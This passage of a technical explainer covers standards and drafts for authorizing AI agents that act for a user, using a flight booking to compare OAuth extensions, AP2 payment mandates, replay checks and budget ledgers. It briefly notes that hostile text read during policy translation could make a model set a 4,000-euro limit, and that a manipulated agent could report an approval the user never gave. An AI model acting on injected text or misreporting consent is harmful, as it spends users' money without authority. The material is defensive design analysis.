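1. The app sends Maria's browser to the authorization server with a "requested_actor" field that identifies the booking agent.
2. The consent screen shows her the agent, and she approves it.
3. The server sends the app an authorization code.
4. The app returns the code with an "actor_token", which authenticates the agent.
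5. The server issues an access token that names Maria, the app and the agent.

```
{
  "sub": "customer-4410",
  "client_id": "assistant-app",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
  "scope": "bookings"
}
```

This is better than an ID token that describes the agent in detail but that Maria never sees. It also separates the app from the agent, which a single "client_id" can't do.

An airline can also start the process by refusing a request and asking for consent. This is convenient if Maria is at her computer, but if the agent finds the 372-euro seat while she is in a meeting, the seat may be gone by the time she looks at her phone. The draft improves what she sees when she consents, but she still has to be available to respond.

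The draft also appears to have stalled. Dissanayaka and Senarath posted the latest version on 25 August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026. The OAuth group never adopted it. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote that it expected the draft's core ideas to survive even if the details changed. For now, a developer who wants this consent screen has to build it without an active specification.

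### Inside the airline

When the agent's request arrives, the airline's booking system may call separate programs for fares, seats and payments. The simplest method is to pass each program the agent's access token. Kasselman and colleagues warn against this because an attacker might find the token in a log file or crash report and use it to start another purchase or raise the amount.

Transaction tokens are meant to prevent this. The booking system exchanges the access token for one that covers only the transaction in progress:

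```
{
  "iss": "Airline's transaction token service",
  "aud": "Airline's internal systems",
  "sub": "customer-4410",
  "transaction_id": "b7f3-0192",
  "details": {
    "action": "buy one seat",
    "price": "372 EUR"
  },
  "caller": "travel-agent-program",
  "exp": "Monday 14:07"
}
```

The payment program can read the 372-euro amount in the token and reject a request for 900. A thief can't use the token as an access token or for a different purchase, and it soon expires. But the amount comes from the agent's request, not from Maria. If the agent had asked for a 900-euro seat and the booking system had accepted the request, the airline would have issued an equally valid transaction token for 900.

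These tokens work within one trust domain. Their specification is not yet an RFC. A proposed charter for the OAuth group sets December 2026 as the date for sending it to the steering group (IETF, 2026).

### From the travel company to the airline

Identity chaining could spare Maria separate approvals at six airlines by letting the travel company's authorization server vouch for her to each airline's server. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes how it combines token exchange with an older standard for presenting a signed grant:

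1. The agent asks the travel company's authorization server to exchange its token about Maria for a grant addressed to the airline's authorization server.
2. The travel company's server issues a short-lived signed grant.
3. The agent presents the grant to the airline's authorization server.
4. The airline's server checks the grant and issues an access token of its own.
5. The agent uses this token to call the booking system.

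The grant might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "Travel company's authorization server",
  "sub": "traveller-88",
  "aud": "Airline's authorization server",
  "scope": "bookings",
  "exp": "Monday 14:10"
}
```

The airline has to match "traveller-88" to its own "customer-4410" and decide whether to believe the travel company. DeCock writes that the airline now knows who originally authorized the request and what they were allowed to do. But as when a login provider signs the credential, the airline knows only what the travel company's server recorded.

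The procedure also works for longer chains of services. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) specifies that programs repeat the same protocol at every boundary between trust domains. If the airline needs a seat from a partner carrier, it can use its authorization server to vouch for the request in the same way. This answers much of the complaint that OAuth covers only a single step from client to service, although each company must trust the one before it, and the final company may have no direct relationship with Maria's.

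Identity chaining is also close to becoming a standard. The IETF's steering group has approved *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), and in August 2026 it was in the queue for publication as an RFC.

The airline should not send its internal transaction token to the partner, because the token may contain details about the airline's systems. DeCock describes a further proposal in which the airline's authorization server reads the transaction token, removes what the partner doesn't need and puts the rest in a grant. The proposal is still an individual draft and had two revisions over the summer.

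#### The identity assertion grant

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is a specialized form of identity chaining for organizations that share a login system. Suppose Maria is travelling for work and her employer's identity provider handles logins for both the travel program and the airline's corporate booking site.

The agent presents the ID token from Maria's login and receives an assertion addressed to the booking site's authorization server. It exchanges the assertion there for an access token. Maria doesn't have to log in again, because both systems already trust her employer's provider.

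Kasselman and colleagues say this is typically for companies whose staff use many online services. An employer can choose services that accept its login system, but Maria can't make six airlines trust her email provider to approve purchases, even if all six let her log in with her email account.

#### When nobody can reach the user

According to the IETF minutes of WIMSE's July meeting, one presenter asked how an agent could get access to a user's data while the user is unavailable, without relying on refresh tokens. One participant suggested transaction tokens, but the presenter objected that they stay within one trust domain. Another suggested User-Managed Access, an older OAuth extension that lets people approve access in advance. A third preferred identity chaining over the identity assertion grant. Others wondered whether the question belonged to the OAuth group instead.

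This exchange partly supports both sides. The experts named several existing mechanisms for when the user is absent, but they didn't agree on which one to use, and a developer at a small travel company would have a harder time choosing.

### Proof that the agent has the key

The OAuth group has already standardized DPoP, the key-binding method that NIST recommends, as RFC 9449. The authorization server puts a hash of the agent's public key in the access token, and the agent sends a signed proof with each request:

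```
ACCESS TOKEN (part)
{
  "sub": "customer-4410",
  "client_id": "travel-agent-program",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the agent's public key" }
}

DPOP PROOF, signed by the agent
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "address of the booking service",
  "iat": "Monday 14:05",
  "jti": "one-time value",
  "ath": "hash of the access token"
}
```

"htm" is the type of web request and "htu" is its address. The airline checks that the key in the proof matches the hash in the access token, that the proof is recent, and that it matches this request.

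The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where the agent would normally put the flight and the price. Encryption protects the body on its way to the airline, but large websites often decrypt traffic at an intermediate server before passing it on. If an attacker controlled that server and changed 372 euros to 900, the proof would still be valid.

HTTP Message Signatures, standardized as RFC 9421, let a program sign selected parts of a request, including a hash of the body. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026), an individual draft, describes how to tie OAuth access tokens to the keys that make these signatures. WIMSE has adopted a similar method for programs that call each other and requires them to sign the hash of the body.

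Signing more of the request can also cause problems, because an intermediate server may have a legitimate reason to rewrite an address, and doing so breaks any signature that covers it. The WIMSE minutes describe a change made partly to deal with this, in which the sender adds the intended audience to the signature so that the signature can stay valid when the address is rewritten.

In July, Karthik Rampalli told WIMSE that subagents often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so a service sees every request as coming from the main agent. One participant asked how subagents could share a credential that requires proof of possession of a key. They can if they all send their requests through the same signing component, but the proof then shows only that the component holds the key, not which subagent asked it to sign.

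DPoP also doesn't give Maria a key. Chu (2026) notes in *OAuth Subject Key Binding* that DPoP binds the token to the client's key and doesn't tell the service about a separate key that the user signs with. In this early proposal from September, Chu suggests that the authorization server list the user's public keys in a new "subject_keys" field. When Maria signs a delegation token herself, that field would give the airline the trustworthy link it lacks between her account and her key.

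### What the combined design recommends

Kasselman and colleagues call their combination an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which is a set of functions rather than a product. They treat an agent as a workload, WIMSE's term for a running program that needs its own identity, and apply methods that companies already use for other programs.

Under the July 2026 version, the travel company would set up Maria's agent like this:

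1. It gives the agent an identifier and checks the agent's software and surroundings before issuing credentials.
2. It issues short-lived credentials tied to a key and replaces them automatically. The language model must not have access to any of them.
3. Maria approves the agent through the ordinary OAuth procedure, preferably after logging in with a passkey.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server with its credentials, not with a permanent client password, and receives an access token.
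5. Services exchange tokens as the request moves through them instead of forwarding the one they received. Identity chaining takes the request across company boundaries.

The draft also requires tamper-evident logs. Each entry must include the agent, the user it acted for (if there was one), the service, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects related requests. It must also record any risk assessment that affected the decision and, if access was withdrawn, the reason. These requirements are more useful than a new token field alone, because a token that names the agent is little help in a dispute if nobody keeps a record of it.

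If the authorization server requires Maria to confirm an action, the agent must get her confirmation through the server, because clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough. Kasselman and colleagues admit that existing protocols aren't well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the service itself to require confirmation.

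The draft's biggest omission is a method for turning the agent's task into a list of required permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a mission, which somebody usually states in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to produce the list, but they place the method outside the draft's scope. For Maria, this step would turn "book me a flight to Berlin for under 400 euros" into a request that the airline can check. An agent could follow every rule in the draft and still ask for permission to make any booking at any price.

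AIMS also leaves out the format of companies' access policies and the standards for judging compliance, since both vary between organizations. That seems reasonable for a general framework, but two companies that both follow AIMS may still have to negotiate what a permission means before their agents can work together.

The combined design also depends on specifications that are still drafts, including those for transaction tokens and WIMSE's credential formats. At the July meeting, the WIMSE authors reported little progress since the previous meeting on the draft for proving possession of a workload's key. A company that wants to use only published RFCs can't yet build everything in the AIMS draft.

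#### Is an agent a workload?

Most people who spoke about AIMS at the July meeting supported it, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, one of its authors. One participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft mixed up definitions. Another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads. Pam D. later said that not every agent is a workload and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would count.

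A company that runs agents on its own servers can inspect them and issue them new credentials every hour. If Maria instead runs a small open-source agent on her laptop, no company can do this. She could still give it an OAuth token, but the airline would have less reason to believe claims about the agent.

The WIMSE group adopted the draft anyway. By 9 September, the group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the one Kasselman and colleagues posted in July. Adoption means the group wants to work on the text, not that it agrees with all of it.

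*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never reassigns, and the platform signs a grant that the agent exchanges for an access token. A service establishes trust with the platform's issuer once for each customer, not with every agent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a different set of OAuth extensions and adds evidence of the user's consent. Aaron Parecki of Okta co-wrote both this framework and the AIMS draft, so even people who favour existing standards are still working on more than one combination of them.

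### The OAuth group's autumn debates

The proposed charter includes an item called "Complex Delegation", under which the OAuth group would develop new mechanisms or extensions for agents, including agents that act across several organizations. The wording is compatible with both sides' positions, but the group would have little need for the item if RFC 8693 and good documentation were enough. The IETF's July agenda already included two presentations on use cases and gaps in agent authorization (IETF, 2026).

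The group began a series of online meetings in September, with more to follow in October. Flanagan (2026) writes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group was examining whether some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold now that agents act with less direct human involvement. The 14 September meeting covered the draft on HTTP Message Signatures. DPoP already protects tokens against simple theft, so the group had to consider how much more proof should accompany each request.

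The joint session with WIMSE followed at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, where another session considered new work on tracing what agents do. Afterward, Flanagan asked why services want to identify agents at all. An airline that wants to limit automated traffic may only need to know that a request comes from software. Before selling a seat, it needs to know that the agent has permission, but not always who gave it. If Maria complains about the charge, the airline needs a record that connects the agent, the permission and the person who gave it.

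Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms, and what information to put in them, will be at least as hard as designing them. The July discussion of absent users suggests the same. Adding a field to a token is easy, but every service that receives it has to be built to handle it.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Developers who connect agents to tools often encounter these rules through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI programs and outside tools or data. An airline could offer flight search and booking through an MCP server, and Maria's agent would connect to it as a client.

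MCP already used OAuth for authorization when its maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements:

- Clearer instructions tell the client how to find out which authorization server protects a tool.
- When an authorization response names the server that issued it, the client must check the name. This makes it harder for a malicious server to pass off its response as another's.
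- A client must not reuse the credentials from one authorization server at another.
- When a client registers automatically, it must state whether it is a web or native application.
- The rules explain how a client can request refresh tokens for long tasks.
- A client that asks for more permission should keep the permissions it requested before. An agent that may search for fares and now wants to book one should ask for both, or it might get a token that can book but no longer search.

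The foundation stresses that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. They help an agent that connects to dozens of tools, since it has many chances to confuse one authorization server with another. The July rules will help an airline establish where a token came from more than they help it work out what Maria asked for. They don't add a field for her agent alongside the one for the app that hosts it, or a way to state her 400-euro limit.

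### What is ready and what is missing

"Adopted draft" below means that an IETF working group has taken on the document.

| Need | Mechanism | Maturity | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the user and the program | "sub" and "client_id" | RFC 9068 | "client_id" may cover every copy of an agent |
| Name a separate acting party | "act" in token exchange | RFC 8693 | No consistent use across kinds of token |
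| State in advance who may act | "may_act" in token exchange | RFC 8693 | Names the actor but sets no limits on the task |
| Show the agent on the consent screen | On-behalf-of-user extension | Individual draft, expired in February 2026 | No active specification, and the user must be present |
| Protect a request inside one company | Transaction tokens | Adopted draft | Cross-company use depends on further drafts |
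| Carry authority between companies | Identity chaining | Adopted draft, approved and awaiting publication as an RFC | The receiving company must trust the sender's server |
| Avoid repeated logins within an organization | Identity assertion grant | Adopted draft | Needs an identity provider that all the services trust |
| Make a stolen token hard to use | DPoP | RFC 9449 | Doesn't protect the body of the request |
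| Protect the request's contents as well | HTTP Message Signatures for OAuth | Individual draft, built on RFC 9421 | The OAuth group is still discussing it |
| Tell a service which key the user signs with | "subject_keys" | Individual draft | Needs authorization servers to record users' keys |
| Combine the parts for agents | AIMS | Adopted draft | Doesn't explain how to turn a task into permissions |
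| Connect agents to tools | MCP authorization rules | Published outside the IETF, July 2026 version | The July changes add no agent field or spending limit |

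## How does a person's instruction become a limit that a service can enforce?

Maria gave her agent an instruction in ordinary language, but an airline's booking system can't check a purchase against an ordinary sentence. Before the airline can turn down a 430-euro seat, a program has to convert her words into fields and values that she approves, and someone's server has to check each purchase against them. This process can lose some of what she wanted, and the final check is difficult when the agent can buy from two airlines at once.

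### Limits on tasks and limits on resources

South and colleagues distinguish task scoping from resource scoping. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows an agent may carry out, which can be as broad as drafting a financial report or as narrow as adding one database entry. Resource scoping specifies the information, tools and interfaces the agent may use or change. "Book me a flight to Berlin" is a task. The resources on Maria's airline account include the fare search, the booking system, her stored card, her air miles and the reservation for her summer holiday.

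They argue that enforcement should be based on resources, because conventional software can check those reliably. A system can list and group its resources, so a rule such as "no access to air miles" gives a yes-or-no answer and still holds if somebody tricks the model. The rule applies equally to an agent, a script or Maria herself, and it fits the access controls that companies already run. By contrast, deciding whether an action helps to book a flight requires interpretation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe Task Shield, a system that checks whether each action contributes to the user's task, but they treat a positive answer as a sign that the action is relevant, not as permission to perform it.

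The argument works well for Maria's air miles and less well for her ticket. The agent needs the booking system and the card to do its job, but access to both would also let it book her a flight to Rome for 900 euros. The limits she cares about most are conditions on a single operation. South and colleagues suggest that agents could use what they know about the service to try to restate task limits as resource limits. For a flight, that means treating "create a booking" as a resource the airline can restrict by route, number and price, which is possible only if the airline's software offers those restrictions.

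### From Maria's sentence to a policy

In the procedure that South and colleagues propose, the user writes the limits in plain words, a language model translates them into a structured policy, and the user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. The policy can use a general language such as XACML (an XML format for access rules) or the service's existing format. The model can belong to the agent or to the service, which has better information about its own resources.

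In a simplified, illustrative format, the translation of Maria's instruction might be:

```
{
  "default": "deny",
  "allow": [
    { "resource": "fare search", "operation": "read" },
    {
      "resource": "bookings",
      "operation": "create",
      "from": "Lisbon",
      "to": "Berlin",
      "count": 1,
      "max_price": "400 EUR"
    },
    { "resource": "stored card", "operation": "charge", "max": "400 EUR" }
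  ],
  "expires": "Tuesday 08:30"
}
```

An airline could enforce every line of this, but it isn't quite what she meant:

| Maria's words | Rule in the policy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "one flight" | One booking | A connection through Madrid is one booking with two flights |
| "at most 400 euros" | Maximum price and card charge | A 390-euro fare may turn into 440 euros with a suitcase, which she can then add only herself |
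| "within the next 24 hours" | The permission expires on Tuesday morning | She may have meant that the plane should leave within 24 hours |
| Nothing about the travel date | No rule | A seat for next March passes every check |

When she reviews the policy, she would probably notice the wrong city, but she could easily overlook a missing date because everything on the screen is correct. South and colleagues warn that users may miss subtle mistakes, and that comparing the policy with the instruction gets harder as the policy grows.

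In their example, a user gives an agent access to the directories for "projectAlpha" but not to the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies access to "financials2023". If somebody later adds a folder called "financials2024", the agent's access to it depends on how the policy treats folders it doesn't name. A policy that denies anything it doesn't name, as Maria's does, is safer, but it also keeps the agent out of harmless new folders.

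The translation step also gives attackers a new target. If the model reads hostile text while it is writing the policy, it may set a limit of 4,000 euros, and the airline will then enforce the wrong limit. South and colleagues suggest keeping permission instructions separate from ordinary conversation. Conseca, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, derives policies only from context that its designers have marked as trusted. DRIFT can revise its constraints while the agent works, which would help if the direct flights sold out, but loosening a limit during the task requires its own safeguard. Progent, for example, requires approval before a policy expands.

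How often a model gets such a policy right is important, but the designs provide very little information about it. South and colleagues report no accuracy figure and leave the evaluation to future work. The AIMS draft places this planning step outside its scope, and so does AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which starts after the agent has worked out what the user wants. Zhou and Zhang write that the correctness of model-generated rules depends on whether the translation preserves the intended restriction. Without a measured error rate for tasks like Maria's, a designer should assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and should put a lot of effort into the review screen.

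### Carrying amounts and recipients in OAuth

A plain OAuth scope such as "bookings" has no place for a price. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396, adds a field named "authorization_details" that holds a list of structured objects. Every object has a type, and the type determines which other fields it may contain. Maria's agent could send the airline's authorization server this:

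```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "flight_booking",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "from": "Lisbon",
    "to": "Berlin",
    "count": 1,
    "max_price": { "amount": "400.00", "currency": "EUR" },
    "payee": "Airline"
  }
]
```

The server can show Maria the route and the price on its consent screen, then put the same object in the access token for the booking system to read. *Provable Authority*, a design paper from the company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), describes the extension as a way to request fine-grained permission for a particular transaction.

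RFC 9396 defines a format for stating limits but doesn't define the specific types of limit. The "flight_booking" type is made up, and airlines could each define it differently, some including baggage in the maximum price and others excluding it. An authorization server must reject a request that uses a type it doesn't recognize, rather than ignore the limit and allow an unlimited purchase.

Even a well-defined limit has no effect if the airline's booking system ignores it. South and colleagues list this dependence on outside parties as a weakness of their approach, since the enforcing service becomes a critical point of failure. Maria's agent can compare prices before it requests a seat, but that only helps if the agent is working properly.

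### Asking Maria in the middle of the task

By noon the cheapest seat costs 430 euros. The agent could open a window on Maria's screen that says "430 euros, is that all right?" and wait for her to click "yes".

Kasselman and colleagues don't accept that click as authorization. It happens inside the software that is requesting broader permission, and the airline has only the agent's report of it. A bug or a manipulated model could produce a report of a click that Maria never made. The access token also still has a 400-euro limit. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want the agent to convert her answer into an OAuth approval before it continues.

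One way to do this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol that reaches the user through a separate device:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a request that identifies Maria and the permission it wants. It can add a short message for her to read.
2. The server gives the agent a reference number and sends a notification to Maria's phone.
3. Maria approves or refuses in an authenticator app. The agent never handles her credentials.
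4. If she approves, the agent obtains a new access token from the server.

The airline now has a token from a server it trusts, so it doesn't need to rely on the agent's claims about Maria. But CIBA covers only requests that the client starts, so it is poorly suited to cases where the airline decides halfway through a purchase that it wants Maria's confirmation.

The approval should also apply to one exact purchase. In the design by Blackburn and colleagues, the person approves a hash of the complete transaction, including the payee, the amount and the fees. If anyone changes the destination account afterwards, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. Blackburn and colleagues cite European payment security rules as a precedent, since these already require a payment's authentication code to match its amount and payee.

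#### How often to ask

A policy can sort actions into those the agent may take, those it may not take and those it must ask about. South and colleagues suggest requiring approval for anything the policy neither allows nor forbids. Maria then doesn't have to think of every case in advance.

People can't foresee every permission an agent will need. In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, a blog post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Deville describes an agent that books a rental car to match a flight, then needs to cancel the car because the flight becomes unavailable. Nobody could have named that booking when granting permission, and the right to cancel any booking would be too broad. Deville proposes that the rental company issue a credential at the time of booking that lets only that agent cancel only that car, until the pickup time. The agent can then cancel the car without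 asking anyone.

Asking people for approval too often can lead them to approve by reflex, a problem that NIST warns about and that South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Deville quotes Andor Kesselman, who co-chairs the foundation's working group on agents, imagining a job spent "just clicking approve, approve, approve".

The worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Deville offers no measurements and cites South and colleagues, who cite a paper on alert fatigue among analysts facing a stream of alarms in security operations centres. Those analysts are a reasonable comparison, but a designer can't infer from their experience whether Maria will stop reading after five purchase requests or fifty.

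Designers can reduce the number of requests by reusing earlier answers. According to Zhou and Zhang, Janus first applies the user's standing rules and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. Any such filter can fail by interrupting Maria over a trivial choice or by letting a serious one through without asking her.

### Mandates for purchases

AP2 turns a shopping instruction into signed mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which supplies the payment details, and to the companies that process the payment. Each mandate has an open form, which contains limits, and a closed form, which refers to one finished purchase.

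If Maria is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs closed ones that must stay within their limits. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat its interpretation of her request back to her before she leaves, much like the review step that South and colleagues propose.

For the flight to Berlin, simplified payment mandates might look like this:

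```
OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE, approved by Maria
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Airline", "Other Airline"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
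  "exp": "Tuesday 08:30"
}

CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE, signed by the agent
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "hash of the airline's signed checkout",
  "payee": "Airline",
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 37200, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": "Maria's card",
  "sd_hash": "hash that links to the open mandate"
}
```

The purchase then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent finds the 372-euro seat, and the airline signs a checkout, which is a record of the item and its price.
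2. The agent hashes the signed checkout and puts the hash in both closed mandates. It signs them with its own private key.
3. The credential provider checks the payment mandates against Maria's limits and issues a payment token.
4. The airline checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the purchase meets the limits in the open checkout mandate. Then it starts the payment.
5. The airline's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt.

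The hash ties the mandates to one cart. If the airline raises the fare to 389 euros, it has to sign a new checkout, and the old closed mandates no longer match. The agent can sign new ones without asking Maria again, because the fare is under her 400-euro limit. The "cnf" field ties the open mandate to the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't close it. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that gives the agent enough time to finish the task.

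#### What the built-in limits can't express

AP2 handles Maria's budget better than her route. It limits checkout mandates with a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items, each with an identifier such as a stock number. These lists work for an instruction like "the red or the blue shoe, one pair". For a flight, the agent would have to list every acceptable seat on every acceptable plane before Maria left for work, and it couldn't add a flight that went on sale an hour later.

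Anyone can define a new kind of limit for AP2 by publishing its name, its fields and the method for evaluating it. A "route" limit would be easy to write, but it would be useful only at airlines that had adopted it, because AP2 treats an unknown limit as a failure. A seller that is unsure whether it can meet a vague request can also ask the user to confirm, so Maria may still get a message during her meeting.

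Amounts also need care because AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, so 400 euros is 40000, but its example of the field uses 100.50. The example for the separate total budget field uses 1000.00, which looks like whole dollars. If a developer copied the first example and wrote 400.00, a service that followed the definition would read it as four euros and block the purchase. In the opposite case, a service that expected whole euros would read 40000 as 40,000 euros and let the agent spend that much.

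Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that AP2's records can show what each participant saw, but that this doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. The mandates are evidence for a later dispute, and AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

#### Visa, OpenAI and Stripe

Two other protocols appeared within a month of AP2 in autumn 2025 and solve different parts of the problem. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous online comparison, describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for servers to confirm that an agent is authentic. The agent signs its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures. The signature would assure the airline that it is dealing with a recognized agent, but the airline couldn't tell from the signature alone what Maria permitted.

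OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol focuses on completing the sale, connecting an AI assistant directly to a seller's checkout and paying through Stripe with a shared payment token. AP2 is meant to produce a record of approval that works with a card, a bank transfer or a digital currency, and it leaves the payment itself to other systems. An airline could sensibly use Visa's signatures to recognize the agent and an AP2 mandate to check the purchase.

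#### Versions and adoption

According to the payments vendor Eco, AP2's latest release is version 0.2.0, from April 2026. Sellers can use it with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Google's standard for letting agents find products, fill a cart and check out without a custom connection to each shop. In UCP's 25 August 2026 version, AP2 mandates are an optional extension that works only if both the business and the agent's platform support it.

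Adoption looks small so far. A caption in *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) says that just 26 sites had adopted UCP in September. This suggests that Maria's agent would find few shops ready for it, although the figure isn't a count of AP2 users, since a seller can use AP2 without UCP or UCP without mandates.

The payment companies seem to expect several protocols to survive. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported on their joint effort the same month. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, was still calling on the industry to establish open standards for verifiable human authorization and limits.

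### Why a signed limit can't keep a running total

Suppose Maria lets her agent spend 400 euros in total, and the agent requests a 300-euro seat from each of two airlines at the same moment. Each airline verifies the signature, sees that 300 is less than 400 and sells the seat. Both checks are correct, but the two purchases total 600 euros, which is more than Maria authorized.

A better signature can't fix this, because a signed record can't change and so looks the same after ten purchases as it did before the first. As with the one-booking limit, somebody has to keep a shared record. Maria could avoid that by giving the agent two separate 200-euro permissions, one for each airline, but then it couldn't buy either seat.

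To prevent this kind of reuse, AP2 forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule binds the agent, the party that Maria's limit is supposed to restrain. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 from August, lists inflating the scope of an authorization or reusing it among an attacker's possible goals.

AP2 also defines a budget limit for repeated purchases, which does require a running total. Whoever checks the limit must add each new payment to the amount already spent under the mandate and approve it only if the sum stays within the limit. The credential provider is well placed to keep this total because every payment from Maria's card needs a token from it. But if she allows two cards from different banks, each bank will see only the payments made with its own card.

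#### Replayed mandates

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) examines a related problem, the repeated use of a single mandate. Agents can submit the same payment twice by accident, because they often retry a request when they get no answer or run several steps in parallel. An attacker might also find a mandate in a debugging log and reuse it.

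A checking program sits between the agents and the seller, and was tested against simulated attacks with a mock shop. Besides the usual signature and expiry checks, it compares a hash of the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted scope with a hash in the mandate, which stops anyone from redirecting the mandate. It also records a one-time number from each mandate and rejects any mandate whose number has already been recorded.

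| Checks in use | Same mandate sent again to the same seller | Mandate redirected to another task or seller |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the context hash | Accepted | Rejected |
| With the one-time number | Rejected | Accepted |
| With both | Rejected | Rejected |

The full system stopped every attack and the basic one stopped none. These results follow from the design, since a program that doesn't check for repeated numbers can't detect them. The more informative results are that neither extra check can replace the other and that both take little time. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, mostly for the signature.

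The study came out in February, before version 0.2 of AP2. The current version has the seller compare the closed mandate with its own signed checkout, which should stop a copied mandate from working at another airline. The simulation also covered only single use, not running totals. If Maria's agent signs two different closed mandates under one open mandate, each can carry a fresh one-time number, and both will pass.

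To stop that, a verifier would have to record that the open mandate has been used and keep the record until the mandate expires. Lan and colleagues kept their records small by deleting each number after a set time, typically 60 seconds, but Maria's mandate lasts a day. Their largest test held about 100,000 numbers in 12 megabytes. A full day at the same rate would need roughly 100 gigabytes, which a payment network could easily store.

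#### Reserving the money first

A single shared total is still not enough if the server reads it and updates it in separate steps:

| Order | First 300-euro request | Second 300-euro request | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 euros spent | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0 euros spent | 0 |
| 3 | 0 + 300 is within 400, approved | | 300 |
| 4 | | 0 + 300 is within 400, approved | 600 |

Blackburn and colleagues avoid this by reserving the money before they authorize the payment. Their ledger handles competing requests one at a time and accepts a new one only if

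money spent + money reserved + new amount ≤ limit.

The ledger checks the limit and reserves the money in one indivisible operation. The first request reserves 300 of Maria's 400 euros. When the second arrives, the total is 600 euros (0 spent + 300 reserved + 300 requested), which is over the limit, so the ledger refuses it even though no money has moved yet.

In the paper's example, a company's purchasing agent has a monthly limit of 25,000 dollars, of which 5,000 remain. Two proposals for 4,000 dollars each arrive together. The system reserves the money for one and replies to the other that there isn't enough left. After making the reservation, it issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction, and expires within seconds or minutes. A program at the payment system recalculates the transaction's hash, uses up the credential and submits the payment.

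ChainIT sells the technology and the paper reports no tests, but the central idea is old. Hotels put a hold on a guest's card for much the same reason. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar condition for Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's budget and history. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time.

Getting every purchase to go through the same ledger is harder. A company can require this of its own purchasing agent. Maria would need a card issuer that reserves money against her mandate, and an agent with no other way to pay. The issuer could then enforce her "one flight" limit as well, by closing the mandate after the first successful payment.

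The system also has to determine whether a payment succeeded. If the airline's reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether Maria has a seat. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as an unknown state, in which the system must find out what happened before anyone tries again. Until it does, 372 of her 400 euros remain reserved, and the agent has to pass up any other seat it finds.

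## How is authority narrowed when one agent hands work to another?

At 14:05, Maria's travel agent finds the 372-euro seat and hands the purchase to a payment agent. Maria allowed the travel agent to spend up to 400 euros at either of two airlines until Tuesday morning. The payment agent needs permission only to pay one airline 372 euros within the next ten minutes. If the travel agent forwards its own credential, a bug or hidden instruction could cause the payment agent to misuse any of the authority Maria granted.

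Attenuation means passing on authority that is no wider than the authority received. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, sets four conditions for it. In slightly plainer notation, with p for the earlier grant (the parent) and c for the later one (the child), they are:

```
actions(c)    ⊆  actions(p)
resources(c)  ⊆  resources(p)
budget(c)     ≤  remaining budget(p)
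expiry(c)     ≤  expiry(p)
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. If the conditions hold at every hop, the last grant in a chain of any length stays within the first one.

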